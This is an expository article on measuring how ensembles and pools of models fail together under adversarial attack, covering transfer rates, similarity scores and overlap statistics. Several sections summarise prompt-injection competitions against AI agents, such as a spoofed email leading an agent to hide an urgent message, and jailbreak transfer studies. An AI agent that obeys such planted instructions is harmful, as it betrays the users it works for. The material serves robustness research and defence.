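# Robustness metrics for ensembles and groups of models under adversarial attack

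## Adversarial inputs, groups of models and the table of attack outcomes

An adversarial input is an input that an attacker has changed or written, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model fail. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, traces research on these inputs back to 1988 and to work on fooling spam filters in 2004. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found that an attacker can compute such inputs from a model's gradients. The gradients give the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest.

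An input that fools one model often fools others, even those with a different design. So the protection a bank gains from running three fraud detectors instead of one depends on how differently the three fail. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure this difference.

The standard image example is a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added an imperceptibly small pattern to a photograph of a panda. This changed the label given by GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) altered a panda photograph so slightly that a person still sees the panda, but commercial GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described a dog. They computed the change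 on other, openly available models, without access to the inner workings of the commercial ones.

With language models, the adversarial change can be an ordinary sentence. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem that asks for the probability of at least ten heads in twelve coin flips, given that the first two are heads. Adding an irrelevant remark about cats to the end of the question changed the model's answer from the correct 7/128 to 7/32, four times the correct value.

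### What a success rate counts

Neither example means much unless we know which changes the attacker may make to an input. The set of all allowed changes is called the perturbation set. For images, it is usually defined by a cap on how much any single colour value can change. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy mostly allowed changes of up to 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and their results depend heavily on that choice. The strongest version of their attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 70% of images at 16 steps, 5% at 8 steps and 1% at 4 steps. Against GPT-5, it succeeded on 97%, 82% and 26% of images at 16, 8 and 4 steps.

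Text has no such natural measure of the size of a change. A researcher can limit the number of words or characters that change, or require that the meaning stay the same, but the second rule is hard to enforce. Rajeev and colleagues checked by hand the altered problems that had led the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to a wrong answer, and found that only about 60% still meant the same as the original. The rest were outside the perturbation set, so the model's "wrong" answers to them were not clearly failures.

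The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which a model fails. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still gets right under attack. The two often have different denominators, so they need not add up to 100%. Rajeev and colleagues, for example, began with 2,000 maths questions. DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model on which they developed the attack, got 382 wrong before any attack, so they attacked only the remaining 1,618. They found a damaging change for 574 of these, an attack success rate of 35%. Robust accuracy is 52%, because it is counted over all 2,000 questions and includes the 382 initial mistakes as failures.

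In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a different denominator, the number of attempts. They ran a public competition in which people hid instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an AI agent reads while it works for a user (an indirect prompt injection). In one scenario, a spoofed marketing email leads the agent to mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are low, but the denominator includes every failed attempt, including those by beginners, and at least one attack succeeded against each model.

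Models can be compared by testing them all on attacks fixed in advance. *PHANTOM* (2026), a dataset of attacks on models that read both text and images, uses the same 1,100 attacks per strategy on every model, and an automatic judge determines which attacks succeed. On one such set, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7.91% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.7, failed 43.64% of the time. Both models faced the same attacks, so the gap cannot come from one having faced harder ones. However, a fixed set measures how a model fares against existing attacks, and an attacker who studies the model may find better ones.

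The theoretical quantity behind all these rates is adversarial risk, the expected error when the attacker picks the worst allowed change for each input. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the definition that most of the later measures build on. For a single model *f*, with *x* the input, *y* the right answer and *S* the perturbation set, it reads

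*risk(f) = average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ y } ]*

where the last term is 1 if the model errs and 0 if it doesn't. True robust accuracy is one minus this number. Nobody can usually compute the maximum, so researchers run an attack and hope that it comes close. An attack that misses some harmful changes makes the model look safer than it is.

How well an attack works depends partly on what the attacker knows. NIST calls an attacker white-box if they know the whole system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box if they know little or nothing about it and can perhaps only send queries and read the replies. Grey-box attackers fall in between. A white-box attacker can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can query the target model many times, or build the attack on a source model of their own and try the result on the target. The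 second method works only because adversarial inputs made for one model can also fool another.

Black-box results can therefore change a lot when someone finds a better attack. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared several attacks that never query the target while building the image, all under the same pixel limit. Two earlier methods reached only 9% and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, though both exceeded 80% on the GPT and Gemini models. Their own method reached 64% on Claude, so some of the apparent difference between the models came from the limits of the earlier attacks. Those two attacks alone might have suggested that Claude fails on different images from its competitors.

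### Three ways to use several models

A model pool is any set of models considered together, whether or not anyone combines their outputs. The meaning of "diverse" depends on how people use the pool.

In an ensemble, the operator runs every member on each input and combines the outputs into one answer by voting or averaging. NIST describes a commercial ensemble that detects phishing pages using several models that analyse different aspects of an image; among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. A majority vote loses the right answer only when enough members fail on the same input, so the useful measure is how often members fail together. An averaged ensemble picks the class with the largest sum of member scores, so one model that is wrong by a wide margin can outweigh two that are narrowly right. For averaging, a count of failures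 is therefore not enough, and the measure has to account for the size of the errors.

In a randomised ensemble, the operator draws one member at random for each input, and only that member answers, which saves a lot of computing. The attacker has to commit to one change to the input before knowing which model will answer, provided that the draw is independent of the input. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) calls this independence crucial because an adversary could otherwise tamper with the choice.

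If two models are equally likely to be selected and an attacker can fool either of them on an image, the system's failure rate on that image depends on whether the same change fools both. The system fails every time if one change fools both, so random selection gives no benefit, and half the time if no change does. Dbouk and Shanbhag's definition covers the general case. For each input, it finds the change that fools the members with the largest total selection probability, then averages those totals over all inputs.

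Often, different companies deploy different models and nobody combines their outputs. An attacker can then try the models one after another, with the same input or a new one each time. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual metrics cover only two extremes, while real attackers operate somewhere in between. Success rates on individual models assume an attacker who targets each model separately, and transfer rates assume one who sends a single input to every model.

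Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a set share of a pool of models, divided by the pool's size. SAR can distinguish pools whose models have identical individual success rates. For example, one input may break all ten models in one pool, while each of the ten models in another needs its own input. Every model in both pools is breakable, but breaking all of the second pool takes ten times as many attacks. For SAR, a model counts as broken if it fails on any of the attacker's inputs, whereas a vote goes wrong only if models fail on the same input.

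### The outcome table

Nearly all of these measures start from an outcome table, with a row for each model and a column for each attack. Each cell records whether the attack succeeded on a single input, or its success rate over a whole test set.

A small table of attack outcomes comes from *MTDeep*, a study of randomised ensembles by Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017). They trained three networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits: a convolutional network (CNN), a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN). Their accuracies on unaltered digits were 99.1%, 98.3% and 98.7%, respectively. The researchers then built one attack against each network, using the one-step fast gradient sign method, and ran every attack against every network on 10,000 test images. The networks are tiny and very old, so their figures are useful for example calculations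 but don't support conclusions about current systems.

| Attack success rate (%) | Attack built on the CNN | Attack built on the MLP | Attack built on the HRNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN** | 88.37 | 52.46 | 25.35 |
| **MLP** | 63.63 | 98.04 | 61.90 |
| **HRNN** | 64.28 | 75.92 | 90.35 |

The diagonal shows each network against the attack built on it, and the other six cells show each network against attacks built on the other two. The success rate here is the error rate over the whole test set, so robust accuracy is 100% minus the success rate. For the CNN against its own attack, robust accuracy is 11.63%. Transfer between networks is far from symmetrical, since the HRNN misclassifies 64.28% of images under the CNN attack, while the CNN misclassifies only 25.35% under the HRNN attack. Sengupta and colleagues used the table to score the pool's differential immunity (how unevenly an attack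 affects its members) and to find the best random mix of the three networks.

The table doesn't show which images make up each percentage, so the same figures could come from different rates of joint failure. In the first column, the MLP fails on 63.63% of images and the HRNN on 64.28%. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so both networks must fail on at least 27.91% of images. The overlap would be 40.90% if the failures were independent, and could be as high as 63.63% if every image that fools the MLP also fools the HRNN.

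The gap is wider still for a majority vote. If the three networks vote and the attacker uses the CNN attack, the first column is consistent with at least two networks failing on 58.14% of images, but also with at least two failing on every image. In the better case, the vote does slightly better than the MLP alone. In the worse case, the right answer never gets a majority, even though the MLP alone would be right on more than a third of the images.

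Picking a model at random is less sensitive to overlap between the models' failures. If each model is equally likely to be picked and the whole test set gets the same attack, the expected error is the average of the column, 72.09% for the CNN attack, regardless of which images each model gets wrong. Overlap matters again when the attacker can choose a different change for each image.

Recording the outcome of each attack on each model can reveal patterns that success rates alone can't show. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) compared injections against several web-browsing agents and found that the injections that broke the most robust model were roughly a subset of those that broke the weaker ones. A low success rate on one model and a high rate on another would be equally consistent with the two models failing on mostly different injections.

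A researcher with the full MNIST record could put four different questions to it:

- Does an attack built on one model carry over to another? The off-diagonal cells already give an average answer.
- Do the models' failures coincide? That takes the image-by-image record, and some notion of how much overlap to expect by chance.
- How bad is the worst attack? It depends on whether the attacker must pick one column for the whole test set, may switch columns from image to image, or may try changes that appear in no column at all, such as a joint attack optimised against all three networks at once.
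- How many attacks does it take to break the whole pool? On any image where the CNN attack fools all three networks, one is enough. The table puts the share of such images somewhere between 16.28% and 63.63%, and can't narrow it further.

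## Transfer rates between two models

The transfer rate measures how often attacks built on a source model also succeed on a target model. Researchers disagree about which denominator to use, so one experiment can yield several quite different rates. Klause and Bunzel (2025) note in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* that the field still lacks consistent and fair ways to compare transferability.

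### The choice of denominator

Suppose that two image classifiers, A and B, both label the same 900 images correctly. An attacker uses A to build an adversarial version of each image, then tries all 900 on both models:

| | Fools B | Doesn't fool B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fools A** | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| **Doesn't fool A** | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| **Total** | 360 | 540 | 900 |

A researcher could report this run as a transfer rate of 33%, 40% or 50%. The attack fools both models on 300 of 900 images (33%). It fools B on 360 of 900 (40%), whether or not it fools A. Of the 600 images on which it fools A, it also fools B on 300 (50%).

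The 40% matters to the operator of B if the attacker sends every image. But an attacker with a copy of A can test the images on it first and send only the 600 that fool it, which raises the success rate per attempt to 50%. Only 20% of the 300 discarded images would have fooled B. Testing on A therefore helps an attacker who wants to make few attempts, though it discards 60 images that would have worked. The 33% matters to someone who runs both models and needs at least one of them to be right.

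All three rates leave out images that either model got wrong before the attack. Some researchers count every input instead, as Sengupta and colleagues did in their table of MNIST results. Say the full test set has 1,000 images, and B mislabels 70 of the 100 excluded images under attack. B's error rate is then 430 out of 1,000, or 43%, although the attack didn't cause some of those errors. This hardly matters on MNIST, where the networks got over 98% of unaltered digits right. But if a classifier is wrong on a fifth of unaltered images, an attack with no effect would appear to transfer 20% of the time.

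The 50% figure can mislead in a different way, by making weak attacks look strong. If an attack fools A on only 100 of the 900 images, probably the easiest ones, and 80 of those also fool B, its transfer rate is 80% by the third method and 9% by the first. This effect may partly explain an early result in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which compared several attacks on four closely related image classifiers. One multi-step attack fooled the network it was built on more than 99% of the time, while the one-step fast gradient sign method fooled it least often. The order seemed to be reversed for transfer. A multi-step attack may well overfit to its source network, but counting only successful attacks would favor the one-step method even if it didn't.

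If an attack fools A on every image, the three rates are equal, because the bottom row of the table is empty. Strong attacks fool undefended image classifiers on nearly every image, but attacks succeed far less often on language models and on any model with a decent defence.

### Transfer to the same wrong answer

So far, B counts as fooled if it gives any wrong label. Klause and Bunzel distinguish non-targeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, from targeted attacks, which aim for a label the attacker has chosen. The same distinction applies to transfer. If an attack makes A label a panda as a gibbon, as the attacker intended, but makes B label it as a bucket, the attack has transferred only in the non-targeted sense.

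Adam and Speciel (2020) argue in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* that transfer is a security risk mainly when the models make the same mistake. If the models make different mistakes, a defender can run both and treat disagreement as a warning. Adam and Speciel therefore count an attack on an ensemble as successful only if every member gives the same wrong answer, and they divide the number of successes by the number of inputs that every member gets right without an attack.

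In the example, suppose A and B give the same wrong label to 120 of the 300 images that fool both. The success rate by this definition is 120 out of 900, or 13%. The models disagree on 540 images: the 300 that fool only A, the 60 that fool only B, and the 180 that fool both in different ways. A defender who checks for disagreement would catch 540 of the 660 images that fool at least one model, or 82%.

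This protection has limits. When the two models disagree, the defender knows that something is wrong but not which answer is right, and the models also disagree on many ordinary images. Someone also has to run both models on every input, which rarely happens when the models belong to different companies.

The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes a large study in which targeted attacks didn't transfer between network architectures. However, Adam and Speciel point out that building a targeted attack on several models at once makes the same wrong answer much more likely to transfer. In a recent example from Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, GPT, Gemini and Claude models all described a dog when shown an altered photograph of a panda, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the attack.

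For AI agents, the distinction often disappears because the attacker wants one particular action. In 39 of the 41 scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' prompt-injection competition, an automatic check looked for a specified harmful action, such as a particular command or button click. Two agents that fail the same scenario have therefore nearly always done the same wrong thing.

### Similarity by Attack Transferability

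A transfer rate describes attacks from one source model on one target model. A single number for each pair is convenient when mapping dozens of models. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues made an early attempt at such a measure in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) by comparing decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible inputs where a model's answer changes. They found that the boundaries of different models lie close together in arbitrary directions, including harmless ones. They also constructed cases in which attacks do not transfer, even between models that are each easy to attack directly.

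Measuring distances to a boundary is slow, though. When Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, tried this method on large modern networks, it often failed to converge. They proposed counting transferred attacks instead and called the result Similarity by Attack Transferability (SAT). For models A and B it is

*SAT(A, B) = log [ max { ε, 100 × (1 / 2N) × sum over x of ( 1{A(x_B) ≠ y} + 1{B(x_A) ≠ y} ) } ]*

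Here *N* is the number of inputs that both models get right, and the sum runs over those inputs. *x_A* is the input after an attack built on A, *x_B* is the same input after an attack built on B, and *y* is the right answer. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the model errs and 0 otherwise.

To compute this metric, we first discard every input that either model gets wrong without an attack. We then attack each remaining input twice, once using each model, and test each resulting input on the other model. We average the two transfer rates as a percentage and take the logarithm. The formula includes the small constant ε only because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

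In the example, the attack built on A fools B on 40% of images. If an attack built on B fools A on 20%, the average is 30% and SAT is log 30, or 3.40. The highest possible score is log 100, about 4.61, which a model gets when compared with itself if the attack always works. The logarithm makes the score sensitive to proportional changes, so going from 1% to 2% transfer counts as much as going from 40% to 80%. This helps distinguish between pairs with low transfer rates, but is less useful to an operator, who would worry far more about the increase from 40% to 80%.

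Hwang and colleagues applied SAT to 69 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used 5,000 images and a 50-step gradient attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. They chose only models with an accuracy between 79% and 83%, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison. The average SAT between the models was 2.73, which corresponds to a typical transfer rate of about 15%. They had to exclude images that either model gets wrong, because each model's ordinary errors, at 17% to 21%, would have been larger than the effect they wanted to measure.

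The basic type of network influenced similarity most. The types were convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image; transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate them to one another; and simpler designs that also mix information between patches. How a network first processes the image mattered about as much as its normalisation layers, activation functions and attention layers. Some convolution variants designed for efficiency made little difference.

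When Hwang and colleagues sorted the models into ten clusters, the clusters sometimes matched the models' input stages rather than their basic types. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, landed in the same cluster as Swin-T, a transformer. Both begin by cutting the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A buyer who picked these two for diversity would get less of it than their types suggest.

Retraining the same design produced much less variety than switching designs. The scores below are averages, and the percentages are the transfer rates they correspond to:

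| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-S (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Five copies of one network trained from different random starting points are mostly vulnerable to the same attacks. Changing the training method, for example by altering the images differently or training without labels, lowers the transfer rate considerably, but not to the 15% typical of pairs among the 69 different designs.

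A low SAT score predicts a better ensemble only weakly. Hwang and colleagues averaged the outputs of all 2,346 possible pairs and measured how far each pair's error fell below the average error of its two members. This reduction had a correlation of −0.32 with SAT, so similarity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between pairs, although they call the correlation strong. Ensembles of five models cut the error by 12.58% when the models came from a single cluster, 14.11% when they came from five different clusters, and 14.01% when they were chosen at random. Avoiding very similar models clearly helps, but careful selection adds almost nothing to a random draw from a varied collection.

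Those errors were also on ordinary photographs. The experiment connects shared weakness under attack with shared mistakes in normal use, but it doesn't show that an ensemble with low SAT scores resists attacks any better.

SAT also relies on the assumption that an attack nearly always fools the model it was built on. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs to make it resistant to them, breaks this assumption. Suppose the best available attack fools a robust model on 40% of images. Two identical copies of this model would score log 40, or 3.69, well below the 4.23 of two ResNet-50s that differ only in their random starting point. The copies would therefore appear to be the more diverse pair, even though they share every weakness.

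Hwang and colleagues acknowledged the problem and left adversarially trained models out of their main study, partly because none on ImageNet had comparable accuracy. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they found an average SAT of 3.15 for five such models and concluded that different methods of adversarial training make models about as different as other changes in training do. The low score could equally mean that the attacks often failed even on the models they were generated on. Reporting each model's score against itself would help separate the two explanations.

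Changing the attack has little effect on the scores for ordinary models. On eight of the 69 classifiers, scores from the 50-step attack had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from AutoAttack, a stronger standard suite of attacks. SAT also rises with the number of images on which two models make the same mistake under attack, so it gives some indication of same-answer transfer between ordinary classifiers.

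### When transfer works in only one direction

SAT averages the transfer rates in the two directions, which is harmless if they are similar. To add a new model to the map with less computation, Hwang and colleagues also tried a version that uses only attacks built on the new model. Its correlation with the full score was 0.82, so direction matters somewhat even among image classifiers of nearly equal accuracy.

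It matters far more among language models. After their competition, which they called the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on 15 models: the original 13, Gemini 3 Pro, and a second version of Kimi K2. Four models that can't process images received only 2,449 of the attacks. A few rows of the resulting table of transfer rates show how lopsided it is:

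| Source of the attacks | Attacks in the set | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% | at least 50% (rerun) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% | at least 12% |
| GPT-5 | 163 | over 10% on all but Opus 4.5 | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models | 0% |

A symmetric score for Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 VL would average the 0% transfer rate from Qwen3 VL to Opus 4.5 with a rate between 44% and 81% in the other direction, giving between 22% and 41%. A pair of models with 30% transfer in each direction would score about the same, yet the two cases call for different precautions. Qwen3 VL is an open-weight model, so an attacker can download it and practise in private indefinitely, but none of the attacks that worked on it worked on Opus 4.5. Anyone who finds an attack on Opus 4.5, however, has a good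 chance of breaking Qwen3 VL with it.

The effort needed to find an attack also differs between models. At the success rates in the competition, one success took about 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest target. An attacker who wants to break many models has to choose between a few attacks that are hard to find but transfer well and many that are easy to find but don't. A single similarity score measures neither how hard an attack is to find nor how well it transfers.

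Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on well-defended models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models rely on simpler tricks. The same pattern could arise without different kinds of weakness if an attack works whenever its strength exceeds a model's resistance. Attacks that beat the most resistant model would then beat all the others, and attacks that beat the weakest model would rarely work elsewhere. Strength alone doesn't fully explain the results, however, because attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, had success rates well below 100% on the other models. Either the models have some separate weaknesses or an attack's success is partly a matter of luck.

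Some of the pattern may come from the tasks rather than the models. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios used in the main part of the competition. If those were the easiest scenarios, attacks on them would succeed widely whichever model they came from. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37, so the attacks that broke it also cover any hard scenarios. A fairer test would compare attacks from the two models only on scenarios where both failed.

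Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may inflate the transfer rates. If someone refines an attack on three other models before it breaks Opus 4.5, it will naturally work on those three.

### Reruns and selected attacks

An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an attack that works once may fail the next time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the models they had originally broken, many failed. Even for the Claude and GPT families and several of the weaker models, they report only that at least half succeeded again.

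We should expect attacks that were collected because they worked once to succeed less often when they are rerun. Suppose that participants make 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are reliable attacks that work 90% of the time and 900 are poor ones that work 10% of the time. The first run produces 180 successes, 90 from each group. If we rerun those 180 on the same model, we can expect 81 of the reliable attacks and 9 of the poor ones to work again. The success rate drops from 100% to 50%, although the model has not changed.

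If attacks succeed only 50% of the time when rerun on the same model, an exact copy of that model would also score 50%. A transfer rate of 40% to another model would then be close to the maximum. Dividing it by the rerun rate gives 80%, a much better measure of how much the two models share. Running every attack several times on every model would be better still. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once, and they recommend repeated runs in future. The Opus 4.5 row contains 44 attacks, so chance can also move a figure by several percentage points, and the figures need a correction for sampling noise.

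Reruns also affect each target's overall transfer rate, because Dziemian and colleagues didn't exclude a model's own attacks from its total. This changes little for most models, but it matters for Opus 4.5, whose overall rate was 2.5%, or about 67 successes out of 2,679. At least 22 of those successes must be reruns of its own 44 attacks. Without them, the transfer rate from other models is at most about 1.7%, so roughly a third of the apparent transfer came from attacks that had already succeeded against Opus 4.5.

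A second bias comes from keeping only successful attacks. In the example with A and B, the competition data would contain the 600 images that fooled A but not the other 300, so we could calculate the 50% but not the 33% or the 40%. We would also miss the 60 attacks that failed on A but would have worked on B. Such attacks could be numerous when the source is well defended. People made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, nearly all of which failed, and we can't tell from the reruns how many of those failed attempts would have broken a weaker model.

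The selection also gives some source models much more weight than others. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which yielded 344 attacks that had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Opus 4.5. A target's overall transfer rate therefore mostly reflects attacks that had broken weak models. They removed exact duplicates, but near-duplicates remained. One group of 63 very similar attacks, all by the same participant, covered 21 scenarios and nine models. Counting those as 63 independent attacks would overstate the evidence.

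Models can rank differently under direct attack than under transferred attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest model to break in the competition, but in the transfer reruns it failed 45% of the time, less often than Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

The same platform hosted an earlier competition in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Participants could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in the material it read. The organisers rechecked the successful attacks with a stricter automatic judge, took up to five for each combination of scenario and model, and tested the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models.

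Attacks that had broken robust models again transferred best, and weaker models were vulnerable to attacks from almost any source. Success rates were highest when each model faced its own attacks. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses, for example Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A symmetric score would capture these shared weaknesses well enough, since the attacks transfer in both directions.

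The agreement between the two competitions is reassuring, but they share a platform and a way of choosing attacks, so they probably share some biases too. OpenAI's o3 was among the best sources of transferable attacks in the 2025 results, but this finding needs particular care because o3 joined the competition late. By then, participants had a stock of attacks that had worked on other models. Attacks reused from that stock would transfer well from o3 however robust it was.

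The 2025 results also show that a modest transfer rate gives a model little protection from a persistent attacker. A single attack per scenario broke the models in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition, so none of the attacks in the set had been developed against them. The number of attacks needed to break a whole pool is a separate measure.

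### The transfer ratio

A different approach keeps the failed attacks and compares success rates on the two models. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to produce content it is meant to refuse), define the transfer ratio as the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source:

*transfer ratio = success rate on target / success rate on source*

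For A and B, this ratio is 40% divided by 67%, or 0.6. It is higher than the earlier 50% because it includes the 60 attacks that worked only on B. The ratio exceeds 1 when an attack works better on the target than on the model it was built for.

Xu and colleagues built prompts with 13 attack methods on four source models (DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and small models from the Qwen and Llama families) and tried them on three others. For three of the 13 methods, the average ratio was above 1:

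| Attack method | Average success on targets | Average transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| DrAttack | 11.42% | 2.62 |
| PAIR | 28.37% | 1.34 |
| Flip | 22.92% | 1.32 |
| PAP | 35.83% | 0.90 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 43.42% | 0.46 |

They attribute the high ratios to the same asymmetry seen in the competitions. Prompts written against a well-defended source model may fail there but still get past a weaker target. A collection of only the attacks that succeeded against the source leaves these prompts out.

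The ratio is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is, though. DrAttack has the highest ratio of the 13 methods, but it succeeded on the targets only about a quarter as often as LLM-Adaptive, which has one of the lower ratios. A high ratio can mean that the attack rarely succeeded on its source model, and the ratio is undefined if the attack never succeeded there.

Averaging the ratios makes this worse. In the survey's main results, DrAttack succeeded 49.5% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 and 2.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the prompts from each source worked on a target 11.42% of the time, the ratio would be about 0.2 for DeepSeek-V3 and 4.6 for Claude, averaging 2.4. Claude's ratio dominates the average only because its denominator, 2.5%, is so small.

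We can avoid this by averaging the success rates before dividing. DrAttack's average success rate across the four sources in the main results is 26.1%, which gives a ratio of 0.44 instead of 2.62. Similarly, PAIR's ratio falls from 1.34 to 0.73 and Flip's from 1.32 to 0.52. All three are below 1, so on the whole these attacks worked better on the models they were built for. The exceptions, where the source was much better defended than the target, are real and matter to the operator of the weaker model, but a single average is a bad way to find them.

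## Whether models fail together more often than chance predicts

A transfer rate starts from one source model. If we record which models fail on each attacked input, we can instead measure how much their failures overlap, whichever model the attacks came from. But weak models fail on many of the same inputs even if they have nothing in common, so we need to compare the overlap with the amount expected by chance.

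### Jaccard overlap

The Jaccard overlap of two models is the number of inputs on which both fail, divided by the number on which at least one fails. In the earlier example with 900 attacked images, models A and B both failed on 300 and at least one failed on 660, so the overlap is 0.45.

If two models each fail on a share *p* of inputs, independently of each other, both fail on *p²* of inputs and at least one fails on *2p − p²*. By chance alone we would therefore expect

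*overlap = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)*

The overlap expected by chance is 0.05 for two models that each fail 10% of the time and 0.82 for two that each fail 90% of the time. By comparison, two models that each fail 10% of the time and share two-thirds of their failures have an overlap of only 0.5. For models with different failure rates *p* and *q*, the chance level is *pq / (p + q − pq)*. A and B failed on 67% and 40% of images, so their chance level is 0.33, and their overlap of 0.45 is somewhat higher than chance.

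Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, compare five language models using a grid of 625 cells, which sorts prompts by how indirectly they make their request and how much authority the writer claims. For each model, an automated search tries to fill every cell with the prompt that draws the most harmful answer. The Jaccard overlap between two models' sets of filled cells ranged from 0.48, for Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4.6, to 0.69, for Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

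The search filled an average of 19% to 28% of the grid, depending on the model. Chance alone would then give overlaps of 0.12 to 0.15, and the reported overlaps are roughly four times as high. But a filled cell doesn't necessarily contain a harmful answer. For GPT-5-Mini, which Munshi and colleagues tested separately, the search filled 72% of cells without finding a single answer above their threshold for harm. Two unrelated models with that coverage would overlap at 0.56 by chance, even though neither had failed. The search also works the same way for every model, so cells that its prompts rarely reach will tend to stay empty for all five.

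Counting only the cells where the search broke a model would be more informative. Munshi and colleagues list 28 cells in which the search broke all five models. If the models failed independently at their average rates, there would be fewer than one such cell. But their counts cover only 489 of the 625 cells, so the exact number is doubtful.

### Adjusting for chance

One way to adjust for chance is to divide the observed rate of joint failure by the expected rate. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed this ratio in *Picking on the Same Person* because they were concerned about people whom every system fails, such as a job applicant rejected by every employer's screening software. The raw share of such people is higher when the systems are less accurate, so they divide it by the product of the systems' failure rates. A ratio of 1 means joint failures are as common as chance predicts.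 For A and B, the ratio is 33% divided by 27%, or 1.25.

Bommasani and colleagues give the range of the ratio as zero to infinity. For any particular failure rates it is much narrower. Two models that each fail on a share *p* of inputs can't both fail on more than *p*, so the ratio can't exceed *p / p²*, or *1/p*:

| Failure rate of each model | Jaccard overlap expected by chance | Highest possible ratio |
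|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 1.11 |

When both models fail on 90% of inputs, they must fail together on at least 80%, so the ratio can't drop below about 0.99 either. Two very weak models will therefore score close to 1 whether they are identical or unrelated.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) applied the same baseline to a whole pool of models. They counted how many models failed on each input and compared these counts with those expected from independent models with the same failure rates. The expected counts follow a Poisson-binomial distribution, a version of the binomial in which each model has its own failure rate. On each of eleven datasets, they tested three commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On every dataset, all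 three systems failed together, and all three succeeded together, more often than the baseline predicts.

On DIGIT, a speech-recognition dataset, the three systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of recordings. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of recordings. All three actually failed on 12.9%, so the ratio of observed to expected joint failures was 4.9. On another speech dataset, FLUENT, the failure rates were 1.9%, 2.5% and 8.1%, and all three systems failed on about 1%, a ratio of about 260. Yet on both datasets, both of the other systems also failed on a little over half of the recordings that the best system got wrong. The ratio is good evidence that failures aren't independent, but it is a poor way to rank pools whose failure rates differ this much.

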